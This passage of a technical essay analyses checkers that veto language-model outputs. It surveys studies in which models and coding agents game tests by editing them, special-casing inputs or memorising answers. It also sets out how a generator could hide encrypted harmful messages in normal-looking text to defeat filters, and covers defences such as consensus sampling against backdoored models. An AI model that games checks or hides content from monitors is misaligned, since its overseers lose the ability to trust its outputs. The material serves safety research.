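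A developer can apply the test without measuring *m*′ and *β*′ separately. After each rejection in a simulated environment, the system could choose at random between a plain redraw and regeneration with feedback. People would then label the accepted second attempts without knowing which method produced them. The share of all second attempts that the checker accepted and the labellers judged misaligned is *mβ* for plain redraws and *m*′*β*′ for regeneration with feedback. The developer would need about 1,000 rejected first attempts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 15.3 and 20 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

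### When the generator learns to pass the check

Feedback can lead a generator to satisfy the checker without fixing the fault. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when it happens within a conversation, without any change to the model's weights. It raises *β* because the remaining misaligned outputs are those that best meet the checker's objections.

In an early experiment, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model play both author and judge (*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*). The judge scored a college application essay against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author then revised the essay. This cycle ran five times. The researchers started from 23 essays written by people and ran each under four settings, with GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 in both roles. Human annotators graded the essays against the same rubric, each seeing only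 one version of any essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as a judge. Human and model scores both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation, the most mechanical part of the rubric. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human scores recovered in later rounds.

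The gap between judge and human scores was clearest when author and judge received the same number of earlier rounds. When one received more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. This gives some support to auto mode's design, in which the agent receives the classifier's earlier denials but the classifier presumably doesn't, because it receives no tool results.

Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Alexander Pan's group, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity. This failure is different because the feedback measured engagement correctly but left out toxicity. A veto has the same weakness if its feedback covers only one rule, since the next attempt may follow that rule and break another.

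These are old models, but newer coding agents show the same pattern. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. They told the models to follow the written task, so a model could pass the altered tests only by cheating. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote a special case for the tested input.

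Allowing several submissions, with feedback about failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the unaltered software-repair tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised the cheating rate on one set of impossible versions from 33 to 38 percent. Assuming the extra passes on ordinary tasks were genuine, allowing more attempts would add more good programs than bad ones if fewer than three in eight tasks were impossible. Because the baseline was a single submission, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts.

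*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent agents on 30 larger programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests, which covered each feature separately, and revise their code after each run. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query.

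Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower than on the visible ones, depending on how the system chose which attempt to revise. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. In one extreme case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

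Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent that tried and failed to make its features work together would also produce a gap. The cause matters little to someone using the visible tests as a veto, because a faulty program passes them either way.

Using the same model as both generator and checker creates another problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared queries where a model could fix a flawed answer unaided with queries where it needed a user's feedback. When the model acted as a judge, it was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on the queries that needed feedback. A checker built on the same model as the generator may therefore be least able to confirm that a fault is gone in the cases where feedback helps the generator most.

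### Limiting the damage from feedback

Zhong and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce cheating, though with models that their developers have since replaced. Letting the agent flag a faulty task for a person and end its run worked well for OpenAI's models. On one set of impossible software repairs, it cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. A regeneration loop should therefore give the generator an accepted way to report that it can't do the task within the rules, because otherwise it can finish only by getting an output past the checker.

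Stricter instructions also helped. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1 percent with one that told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. The stricter wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original problems. On the larger software repairs, GPT-5's cheating fell only from 66 to 54 percent. The models received these instructions at the start, and they might work less well after a rejection, when the agent has already begun looking for a workaround.

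Hiding the tests from the agent cut cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored that performance and prevented the agent from editing them, but it could still write special cases to pass them. This suggests that feedback after a veto should describe what the user did and didn't authorise without revealing the pattern that triggered the rejection. An operator can also run a second check whose verdicts never reach the generator, like the hidden tests in *SpecBench*.

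That second check must be good at catching outputs that have already passed the first. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to spot programs that had cheated, the models caught 86 to 89 percent on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the software repairs. An operator who measured such a checker on ordinary faulty programs could therefore underestimate how often it misses cheating.

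### Masking forbidden tokens

A constraint can make some outputs impossible, which instructions can't do. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Masking, one such constraint, gives zero probability to any token that would break a rule and rescales the rest. If the rule is a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a database query, the finished output always follows it, so the system never has to regenerate it to fix the format.

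But masking distorts the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a model writes five binary digits at random, and the rule allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Redrawing until a string is valid would give each valid string a probability of 1/17. Masking allows a first digit of 0 because 00000 is valid, so the model still begins with 0 half the time. The mask then forces every later digit to be 0, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

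This distortion can make a model fail to follow its instructions. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked a model for a binary string ending in 1. Without constraints, it produced one about 90 percent of the time. When they masked its output with the same 17-string rule, every string had the right format, but only 30 percent ended in 1.

Masking can turn an obvious violation into one that the checker misses. Suppose an agent may send email only to Anna and Mark, but it starts addressing a message to Maria, an outside contact. Once it has written "Mar", the mask allows only "k", and the message meant for Maria goes to Mark. A checker would have seen a forbidden recipient in an unmasked draft, but now it sees a permitted one, and the message may still contain something that Mark shouldn't read.

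The correct probability for each next token takes account of what is likely to follow:

correct probability ∝ model's probability for the token × chance that the model would then finish with a valid output

In the binary example, a string that begins with 0 has a 1/16 chance of being valid if the model continues freely, and a string that begins with 1 is always valid. The weights are therefore 1/32 and 1/2, which give the first 0 its correct probability of 1/17. For a real language model, calculating these chances exactly would require considering every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate them.

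Park and colleagues estimate the chances of finishing validly by repeated sampling. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability led to invalid outputs on each attempt. After generating 00000 once, it lowers the weight of starting with 0 because that choice rarely leads to a valid output. With enough samples, its outputs approach the correct distribution, but Özgü and colleagues found that it ran up to 20 times slower than masking. Their own method, SHIM, trains a small model once for each grammar to estimate the chance of finishing validly. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking and, on average, came four to five times closer to the correct distribution, measured by KL divergence.

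### Rejecting tokens and backtracking

If the checker can judge unfinished outputs, the system can reject a bad token before the generator writes the rest. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, analyse this with a process verifier, a checker that determines whether a partial output can still lead to an acceptable one. In tokenwise rejection, the generator redraws each token until the verifier accepts one.

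Tokenwise rejection can take far fewer calls to the generator than redrawing whole strings. Suppose the only acceptable output is a string of *D* zeros, and the generator picks each digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Redrawing whole strings takes an average of *D* × 2ᴰ calls, while tokenwise rejection with a perfect verifier takes an average of 2*D*. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40. But tokenwise rejection distorts the output distribution in the same way as masking, because it also considers only whether a valid ending exists.

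*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes tokenwise rejection faster and corrects some of the distortion. Masking may require checking over 100,000 tokens at each step, but this method checks only the token it draws from the model. If that token breaks the rule, the method removes it from the options for that step and draws again.

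The rejections also help detect dead ends. Let *Z* be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at a step. A low *Z* means that the model has written itself into a corner. For example, under a rule that no word may exceed five letters, a model that has written "a 30-yr fixed mortg" has no natural way to continue. To estimate *Z* without checking the whole vocabulary, the method keeps drawing until it finds a second permitted token (which can be the same as the first), then calculates:

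estimate of *Z* = (1 − *ψ*) / (*n* + 1)

Here *ψ* is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and *n* is the number of rejections over both searches. The estimate is right on average. The system writes several versions of the output in parallel and uses these estimates as weights to drop versions that have reached dead ends and copy more promising ones.

Another way out of a dead end is to erase part of the output. In the backtracking algorithm by Botta and colleagues, each step works as follows:

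1. The generator adds a token, and the verifier checks the output so far.
2. If the verifier rejects it, the algorithm erases the last few tokens.
3. The generator rewrites the erased positions with its most probable token each time, which brings the text back to familiar ground, where it makes fewer mistakes.
4. The algorithm counts the backtrack against a fixed quota.

When the researchers used a trained verifier to help a model write test cases for Python functions, backtracking improved accuracy, variety and efficiency. But once the algorithm uses up its backtracking quota, it stops acting on the verifier's rejections and finishes the text, so an operator who uses it as part of a veto still needs to check the finished output.

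Trained verifiers make errors, and small errors can accumulate over a long output. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a generator that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random under a rule that forbids *c*. The verifier scores each partial output by its chance of ending acceptably, but overrates those ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 10 percent, the sampler picks *a* about 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. After 50 letters, a string of all *a*'s is about 117 times as likely as a string of all *b*'s (1.1⁵⁰), though the two should be equally likely. The overall distance from the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to *ε* times the square root of the length, until it nears its maximum.

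Every string in this example follows the rule, so the error affects only which permitted outputs the system produces. The same mechanism could make misaligned outputs more likely if the verifier scored each step towards them slightly too high.

Their sampler, VGB, limits this by backtracking at random. At each step, it can add a token or erase the last one, with these weights:

- adding a token: the model's probability for the token × the verifier's score for the extended output
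- erasing the last token: the verifier's score for the current output

If a partial output's score is 10 percent too high, the sampler gives 10 percent more weight both to moving into that output and to moving back out of it. The two effects balance, so errors in these scores don't build up in the finished outputs. If the check on finished outputs is exact, their distribution approaches the correct one even though the intermediate scores are wrong. With an imperfect final check, VGB can't reach the correct distribution, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that errors don't compound with length.

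VGB takes extra steps. The basic version's guaranteed running time grows roughly with the cube of the output's length, and a refinement reduces this to the square. In one experiment, a small model had to write sentences without the letter e. A language-model judge found VGB's sentences more coherent than those from ordinary masking, but the researchers acknowledge that VGB's benefits largely require more computation.

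Backtracking can erase text, but it can't undo an action that has taken effect. An agent can still use it while composing a command, or in a sandbox that the system can reset. These samplers also need the model's token probabilities, which a company using another firm's model may not be able to get in full.

### What a constraint can express

A constraint works well for anything the system can determine from the output itself or list in advance. It can require valid JSON, allow only three tools, limit edits to one folder or restrict messages to approved addresses. If the system enforces the constraint correctly, it misses no violations of that kind. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), which studies mismatches between constraints and intended outputs, finds that when the two match, a small model gains more from the constraint than a larger one.

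A constraint can't express intent if the same output is right in one context and wrong in another. In the permission tests by Jing and colleagues, the business had authorised the same refund in two of four contexts. A rule that allows refunds would permit it in all four, and a rule that forbids them would block it in the two where it was authorised.

A constraint may also remove only errors that the checker would have caught anyway. Suppose that 60 of every 100 outputs on the hard prompt go to a forbidden address, 30 are misaligned in other ways and 10 are good, and that the checker catches every forbidden address. All of its misses (15.3 on average) are then among the other 30 misaligned outputs. If the system excludes forbidden addresses without changing the proportions of the rest, the base rate of misalignment falls from 90 to 75 percent, but the checker's miss rate rises from 17 to 51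 percent. The system then releases a misaligned output on 38 percent of single attempts instead of 15.3 percent, and a good one on 25 percent instead of 10.

Like free redraws, the constraint here makes the system release something more often, but about 61 percent of releases are misaligned either way. A constraint would help more if it prevented errors that the checker tends to miss. For example, if the checker can't tell which of two similar jobs belongs to the user, the system could allow the agent to cancel only the job that the user named. If the user said only "cancel my job", someone still has to decide which job that means before writing the constraint.

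## Misaligned outputs that checking cannot be relied on to catch

A better checker would prevent some misses. A stronger model may decode a disguised command that fooled a weaker one, and in Beno's tests the same model caught many more violations once its rules were clearer. Other misses would remain however well the checker reasoned. Its input may lack the evidence it needs, several individually harmless outputs may combine to cause harm, or the generator may produce something the checker has no practical way to evaluate.

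### Missing evidence

Suppose an agent wants to cancel a job, and the checker's input would be exactly the same whether the job belonged to the user or to a colleague. The checker then has to treat both cases alike. If it accepts a share *a* of these actions, its miss rate is *a* and its false-alarm rate is 1 − *a*, so for such cases:

*α* + *β* = 1

Tossing a coin gives the same total error. A more capable model can only trade one kind of error for the other, and the operator has to supply more evidence to reduce both.

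The checker often lacks evidence of whether the user consented. A better classifier might avoid some of auto mode's mistakes about consent, but sometimes the user's words don't show whether they consented, and the checker can find out only by asking. The checker may also lack a record of where a detail came from, as with the job name that auto mode's classifier couldn't trace. In such cases, the operator can have the system record the source of each detail.

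Harm that appears only later is harder to catch, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. They argue that in some situations the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. In those situations, a veto before the action takes effect rests on a prediction. A small trial whose effects the operator can undo may improve that prediction.

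### Harm spread over several outputs

A checker can judge every output correctly and still let harm through. For example, five answers might each contain one ordinary step of a dangerous procedure. Each answer is harmless alone, but someone can combine them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) leaves such combinations out of its proofs about output checking, in which a policy is a fixed set of forbidden outputs. To prevent the combination, the checker would have to reject at least one step, which is a good output for almost everyone else who asks for it.

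Giving the checker the whole conversation helps if all the pieces are in it. OpenAI did this with the monitor it added after its internal model split up a blocked item. But an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts, or over models from different companies, so no single checker reads all the answers.

### Outputs that are too hard to evaluate

Programs provide the clearest cases. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Running the program for a million steps reveals no violation but doesn't show that the next million will be safe.

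No general method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, because it would also have to determine whether any given computation ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Amer and colleagues conclude that, when a generator can produce every finite string, a checker can catch every bad output without rejecting good ones only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output complies with the policy. If no algorithm can, any checker that catches every bad output also rejects infinitely many good ones.

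Infinitely many errors can still be a negligible share of real traffic. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle arose in adversarial cases rather than typical ones. Amer and colleagues also show that for any fixed mix of outputs, there is a checker that blocks every misaligned output and rejects as small a share of permitted outputs as the operator chooses. This checker has a list of the most common outputs, passes the permitted ones on it and blocks everything else. However, someone has to know which outputs on the list are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no algorithm can work this out for every list.

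Accuracy on ordinary requests also doesn't protect against people who design their requests to defeat the checker. If attackers send one in every 1,000 requests and succeed a tenth of the time, one request in 10,000 ends in harm, however accurate the checker is for everyone else.

Real models have a length limit, so they can produce only finitely many outputs, and a perfect checker exists in principle. The practical question is how much computation it would need.

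### The output-filter theorem

Ball and colleagues address that question with a proof based on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that anyone can read it after a set amount of computation but nobody can read it much sooner, even with many computers working in parallel.

The puzzle's maker usually chooses two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* and another number *r*. To solve the puzzle, a reader squares *r*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and does the same to each result, for *t* squarings in all. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Because the maker knows the primes, they can take a shortcut by replacing the enormous exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

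For a toy puzzle with primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77. Starting from *r* = 2, ten squarings end at 16. The maker instead divides 2¹⁰ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. In a real puzzle, *t* can be so large that only the maker could finish. Nobody has proved that this construction is secure, though decades of cryptographic experience support the assumption that it is.

The theorem's assumptions about the filter are generous by practical standards. The filter reads both the prompt and the answer, and it may use more computation than the generator. It may also have trained on examples of harmful and harmless outputs, or on an approximate description of what counts as harm. But it can't do enough computation to break the puzzle, and it can't look up the true harmfulness of an output.

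The proof starts from any model that writes sufficiently varied text, which we can take to be harmless, and builds an altered model from it:

1. The altered model makes a time-lock puzzle and uses the solution as a key to encrypt a harmful message. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted message look like a string of random digits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among possible tokens. The altered model uses the string from step 1 instead, so its text looks just like the original model's.
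3. The sampling method keeps track of leftover randomness and reuses it for later tokens. Someone with the finished text and the original model's probabilities can therefore work backwards and recover the string.
4. Ball and colleagues then define harm to match. Their definition recovers the string, solves any puzzle in it, and rates the text as harmful as the hidden message. It almost always gives the original model's texts the same rating as before.
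5. If a filter could tell the two models' texts apart, it could also tell the puzzle string from random digits without doing the work of solving the puzzle. The assumption about time-lock puzzles rules this out.

The filter must therefore reject the altered model's harmful texts at almost the same rate as the original model's harmless ones. This makes 1 − *β* nearly equal to *α*, so a filter that raises false alarms on 1 percent of harmless texts misses about 99 percent of the harmful ones. The result is the same as when the evidence is missing, except that here the evidence is in the text and the filter doesn't have enough computing power to extract it.

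### How far the theorem reaches

Ball and colleagues prove that for any such model there is an altered version, and a definition of harm, that together defeat every efficient filter. Their theorem doesn't establish how often a checker misses ordinary misaligned outputs, such as one that deletes a shared folder. They construct both the altered model and the definition of harm for the proof, and they don't show that filters fail under a definition an operator would use.

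It is also unclear who would be harmed by a message that takes an astronomical amount of computation to read. The proof's definition of harm doesn't have to run on a computer, so a message can count as harmful even if no real reader could solve its puzzle. Ball and colleagues note that the puzzle can be easier, but then the result covers only weaker filters. This version seems more relevant in practice, because a check usually has to finish in seconds, while an accomplice could spend a week on the puzzle.

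A sender and a reader who share a key can already exchange hidden messages without a puzzle. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, used an existing scheme to hide fictitious 20-digit card numbers in pictures from an open image model. The pictures looked ordinary, and the decoder recovered the full number from all 150. A checker without the key would have had little chance of rejecting the pictures because of the hidden numbers.

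Ball and colleagues say their related theorem about prompt filters uses contrived models, but they warn against dismissing such results. They point to a 2016 attack that stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a weakness that had seemed only theoretical. This is a fair reason not to promise that an output filter will stop a generator that deliberately hides harm. Their proof does not establish their broader conclusion that alignment can't come from separating a system's intelligence from its judgement. A veto can still stop most overeager actions and honest mistakes, since nobody has disguised them.

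### Checkers that accept nothing false

In some narrow domains, a checker can have a miss rate of zero. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, so it never accepts an invalid proof. It may still reject a valid one, for instance by running out of time, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that this is less of a problem because the system can generate more proofs until one passes. When *β* is zero, *mβ*/*s* is also zero, so even unlimited redraws release no invalid proofs.

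Few domains have a checker that accepts nothing false. Stroebl and colleagues list 20 papers that pair a language model with a verifier, and the eight that have such a checker all use proof checkers in mathematics. The papers on programming, planning and general questions rely on unit tests or on models as judges. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it receives. If that statement mistranslates the user's question, the system may deliver a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

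An operator could also require the generator to prove that each program never writes outside one folder, and reject any program without a proof. Pérez-Acle calls such evidence a certificate, which is quick to check but may be very hard to find. Some safe programs, however, have no certificate the checker accepts. Pérez-Acle proves that any set of rules *n* bits long that admits no unsafe program leaves out a safe program of about *n* bits, so adding rules never removes the problem.

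But an operator may not need every safe program. Pérez-Acle suggests deciding which programs the system must accept and which it must refuse, then looking for a checkable set that contains all the programs it must accept and none that it must refuse. For example, a company might promise to run only programs built from a few approved functions, leaving it free to reject everything else. Amer and colleagues warn that such rejections can themselves be unsafe, because a rejected output may contain a warning or remedy that somebody needed.

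### Limiting what an output can do

A system can also judge an action when a program attempts it, instead of predicting it from the program's text. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever contact an outside server. But a system that intercepts all network requests can let the program run and stop it just before the first forbidden request. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind never misses a forbidden action or blocks a permitted one, provided that someone can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action.

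Those conditions exclude many of the hard cases. If a program is allowed to write files and the harm is in what it writes, the monitor still has to evaluate the contents, which was the original difficulty. A list of forbidden actions, like any fixed constraint, also can't make an exception for actions that someone has consented to.

Restrictions still help because they leave the checker less to judge. Codex's sandbox has no network access, so the reviewer doesn't need to work out whether each local command might send data out. The restriction also limits the damage from anything hidden in actions that skip review, though a program can still do harm inside the folder it is allowed to edit.

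### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues avoid judging the content of outputs at all. Their method, consensus sampling, compares how likely several models were to produce the same output. Suppose an operator has *k* models and believes that at least *j* of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm then repeats these steps up to *K* times:

1. It picks one of the models at random and draws an output from it.
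2. It asks every model for the probability of producing that output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *j* lowest figures divided by the average of all *k*.

If no output passes within *K* rounds, the system abstains.

In an invented example, two of three models are safe. If the three models would produce a sentence with probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 percent, the algorithm accepts it 94 percent of the time. If the third model has hidden a message in its text, it may give that text a probability of 50 percent, while each safe model gives it one in a billion. The algorithm then accepts the text about six times in a billion.

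For every possible set of unsafe outputs, the chance that consensus sampling releases one is at most *K* times the average risk of the *j* safest models. If two safe models each write a planted vulnerability once in a million answers, the risk after ten rounds is at most ten in a million, whatever the third model does. The operator doesn't have to define harm or recognise it. The output-filter theorem doesn't rule out this guarantee, because consensus sampling uses the models' probabilities as well as the text.

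The guarantee holds only if the models that the operator counts as safe are safe, and if the operator gets true probabilities from all of them. Agreement doesn't protect against failures that these models share, just as extra judges don't help when they share errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models.

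Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid card numbers in its images. Choosing a source at random would be unsafe a third of the time, but consensus sampling never released an image with a hidden number. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of such releases could be as high as 12 percent. The method's main drawback is abstention. The expected abstention rates in the table follow from its formula.

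| Rounds allowed | Abstained in the test | Expected to abstain | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 1 × the safe models' average |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 2 × |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 3 × |
| 4 | 0% | 6.25% | 4 × |

These abstentions are effectively false alarms, since two of the three sources would have given the user a harmless image. The abstention rate is also close to the best case, because the two safe sources were the same model. Different language models may overlap very little on a long answer. If two safe models overlapped by 95 percent on each token and the overlaps multiplied, their overlap on 200 tokens would be about 0.0035 percent. With a third, hostile model in the group, the system would abstain on 99.8 percent of prompts even after 100 rounds. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified outputs, so the method may be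 better suited to choosing an agent's next action than to generating free text.

The guarantee also covers only one response at a time. Each response can leak up to log₂(*K* + 1) bits of a secret, or about 2.3 bits with four rounds. A 20-digit card number has 67 bits, so after 29 responses the guarantee no longer rules out a leak of the whole number.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. If the last round fails, it releases one of the candidates it had rejected. The added risk is small only if the original method would rarely have abstained, and the system can no longer refuse when every candidate is bad.

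### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps a checker that judges each action but makes it account for its own uncertainty. The checker considers many theories of how the world works, including what counts as harm, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each theory as data arrives. When an agent proposes an action, the checker calculates the probability of harm under each theory and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold under any plausible theory.

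The checker ranks theories by probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction *f* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

| Theory (invented example) | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 30% |

The average chance of harm over the theories is about 1.8 percent, so a checker that used the average with a 5 percent threshold would accept this action. With *f* at 4 percent, theory C counts as plausible, so the cautious checker assumes a 30 percent chance of harm and rejects the action.

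Suppose the operator accepts a chance *δ* that the guarantee fails. If *f* is smaller than *δ* times the probability that the checker gave the true theory before any data arrived, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true chance of harm never exceeds the checker's estimate for any action. This guarantee holds even when the agent's choices affect the data. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations.

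The guarantee requires the checker to include the true theory among its candidates, receive informative data about harm and calculate the probabilities correctly. The last requirement makes the guarantee compatible with the theorem by Ball and colleagues, because an ideal Bayesian checker could do unlimited computation and open any time-lock puzzle, but a practical approximation couldn't.

Data about harm can also mislead a checker. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering with the record as itself a harm, so that the checker tries to prevent the first instance of tampering.

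Their experiment shows how many good actions this caution can block. An agent chose among ten levers with uncertain rewards for up to 25 turns, and a reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the run. The experiment started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95 percent guarantee would require *f* to be below 0.005 percent. With *f* close to zero, the checker rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. With *f* close to one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the checker did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

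Bengio and colleagues list the lack of any limit on overcaution as one of their open problems. Limiting the risk of each action also leaves considerable risk over many actions. If every action has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

A measured miss rate applies only to the generator it was measured on, and training on the checker's verdicts changes that generator. Suppose a checker catches 83 of every 100 misaligned outputs. Training that rewards accepted outputs will make the 83 rarer, but it doesn't discourage the other 17 and may make them more common. If it removed all 83 and left the 17, the generator would produce fewer misaligned outputs, but the checker's miss rate would have risen from 17 to 100 percent. Unlike feedback within one session, this change stays in the model's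 weights and affects every later user. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses, but they didn't test this. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) hypothesises that ordinary safety training can take the place of the deliberate adversary that the cryptographic proofs require. The paper concerns probes of a model's internal activations, so it is indirect evidence about vetoes on finished outputs, and it doesn't establish how quickly a veto's miss rate would rise. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the release checker's verdicts out of training, and should have people label new outputs to remeasure *β* after every training run.
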